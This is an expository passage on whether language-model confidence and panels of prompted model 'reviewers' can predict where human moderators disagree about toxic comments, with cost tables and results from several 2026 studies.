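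The model's confidence did not predict human disagreement. Low confidence identified the quarter of comments that divided annotators most with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The model was often very confident about sarcastic comments that divided annotators. For example, it rated "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" as 96% likely to be toxic, while 59% of annotators called it toxic.

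Yadav got a much better signal, with an AUROC of 0.75, by asking the same model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, and averaging the uncertainty of its answers. But the AUROC fell to 0.52 on a hate speech dataset from other platforms, perhaps because questions designed for toxicity didn't match what people disagreed about there. Perspective API's ordinary confidence did track disagreement fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 on a smaller sample, although the API had been trained on this dataset.

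A comment that divides people is also not necessarily one where an automatic decision is risky. Yadav's main example sets the cost of leaving up a toxic comment at 5, removing an acceptable one at 1 and asking a person at 0.5. If p is the chance that the comment is toxic, estimated from the share of annotators who called it toxic, the expected costs are

leave up: 5p
remove: 1 − p
ask a person: 0.5

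The table shows how much a human review saves compared with the cheaper automatic decision.

| Share who call it toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Saved by asking a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

Review reduces expected loss most when about 17% of people find a comment unacceptable, because that one objection in six may indicate a serious mistake. At 50%, review provides no benefit, because removing the comment automatically has the same expected loss as asking someone. If both kinds of mistake were equally serious, the automatic decision would be riskiest at 50%, where disagreement is also highest.

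In the test, System One's confidence was the better guide for reducing costs, even though it didn't help find disagreement. Yadav attributes this to coincidence. The model overestimates toxicity so much that at a score of 0.5, only about 24% of annotators call the comment toxic. Its least confident scores therefore fall near the point where review reduces costs most, which is when 17% of annotators call a comment toxic. After Yadav corrected the scores to match annotators' votes, sending the comments closest to 50% to a person was slightly worse than choosing at random. Yadav recommends correcting the scores and then sending the comments with the highest expected cost for review.

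These calculations treat a 50–50 vote as a 50% chance of error, which Yadav acknowledges is a modelling choice. They also assume that asking a person resolves the case for a fixed price. If the team is divided, a colleague might have decided the opposite, so the platform would be paying for a decision that is no more consistent than before.

### Language models as stand-in reviewers

A new community has no log of its moderators' decisions to learn from, but it could ask a language model to play several reviewers and see whether they disagree. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave GPT-5.4-Nano five prompts, each with a different focus: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Under each prompt, the model decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification.

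The simplest signal is how evenly the five votes split. Wawer and Chudziak also measured how similar the justifications were, using software that assigns similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. They sorted 1,000 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus into four groups, counting four or more matching votes as agreement.

| Votes | Justifications | Comments | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
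|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Disagree | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Disagree | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

Human annotators disagreed most about comments where the prompted reviewers gave similar reasons but reached opposite decisions. The signal combining votes and justifications correlated at 0.41 with the spread of human ratings. Its AUROC for finding the most disputed quarter of comments was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the entropy of the five votes alone. A classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement did about as well, at 0.73.

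A correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in human disagreement. The prompted reviewers also disagreed far too often for a team to rely on calling a panel whenever their votes split. They split on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so the team would still need panels for more than three-quarters of them.

The advantage of the combined signal disappeared when Wawer and Chudziak used five identical prompts and varied only the random seed. The disagreement therefore comes largely from viewpoints that the researchers chose, and a real team may disagree about other things. For example, it might have nobody who holds the views in the free-expression prompt, but three people who differ about sarcasm.

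The method also can't identify why people disagree. The researchers' example is a comment accusing "these people" of destroying everything "we" built. Two prompted reviewers wanted to remove it as an attack on a group, and two wanted to keep it as political speech. They may have disagreed because their values conflict, or because the text doesn't show who "these people" were, in which case seeing the thread might have settled the question. Wawer and Chudziak add that a model's written reasons may not be what produced its decision.

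Other studies cautiously support using models to find difficult comments. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders. In the studies where the coders were more reliable, the models agreed with a held-out person on about 89% of clear texts but only 66% of texts that divided people. When a model disagrees with a moderator, that is therefore some evidence that the comment is hard for people too.

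Agreement between models is less reassuring. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on four datasets of harmful or unacceptable posts. The models generally became less certain as human disagreement rose. But when they gave a rating that no human annotator had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. More capable models may behave differently, but a stand-in panel could still agree unanimously on a judgment that no moderator would make.

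It is reasonable to use prompted reviewers to help decide which comments people should look at first. They can't replace the moderators' votes, because the models don't belong to the community and have no authority to interpret its rules. None of these studies tested whether the models could predict disagreement within a working moderation team.

A team can check whether a model predicts disagreement by having pairs of moderators independently review a few hundred random comments. Suppose the pairs disagree on 20% of comments overall, but on 40% of the quarter the model ranks most likely to cause disagreement and 13% of the rest. The ranking is then useful, although about half of the disagreements are still outside the flagged quarter. Once the system is running, the team should keep sending a small random share of unflagged comments to panels so that it can find disagreements the model misses.
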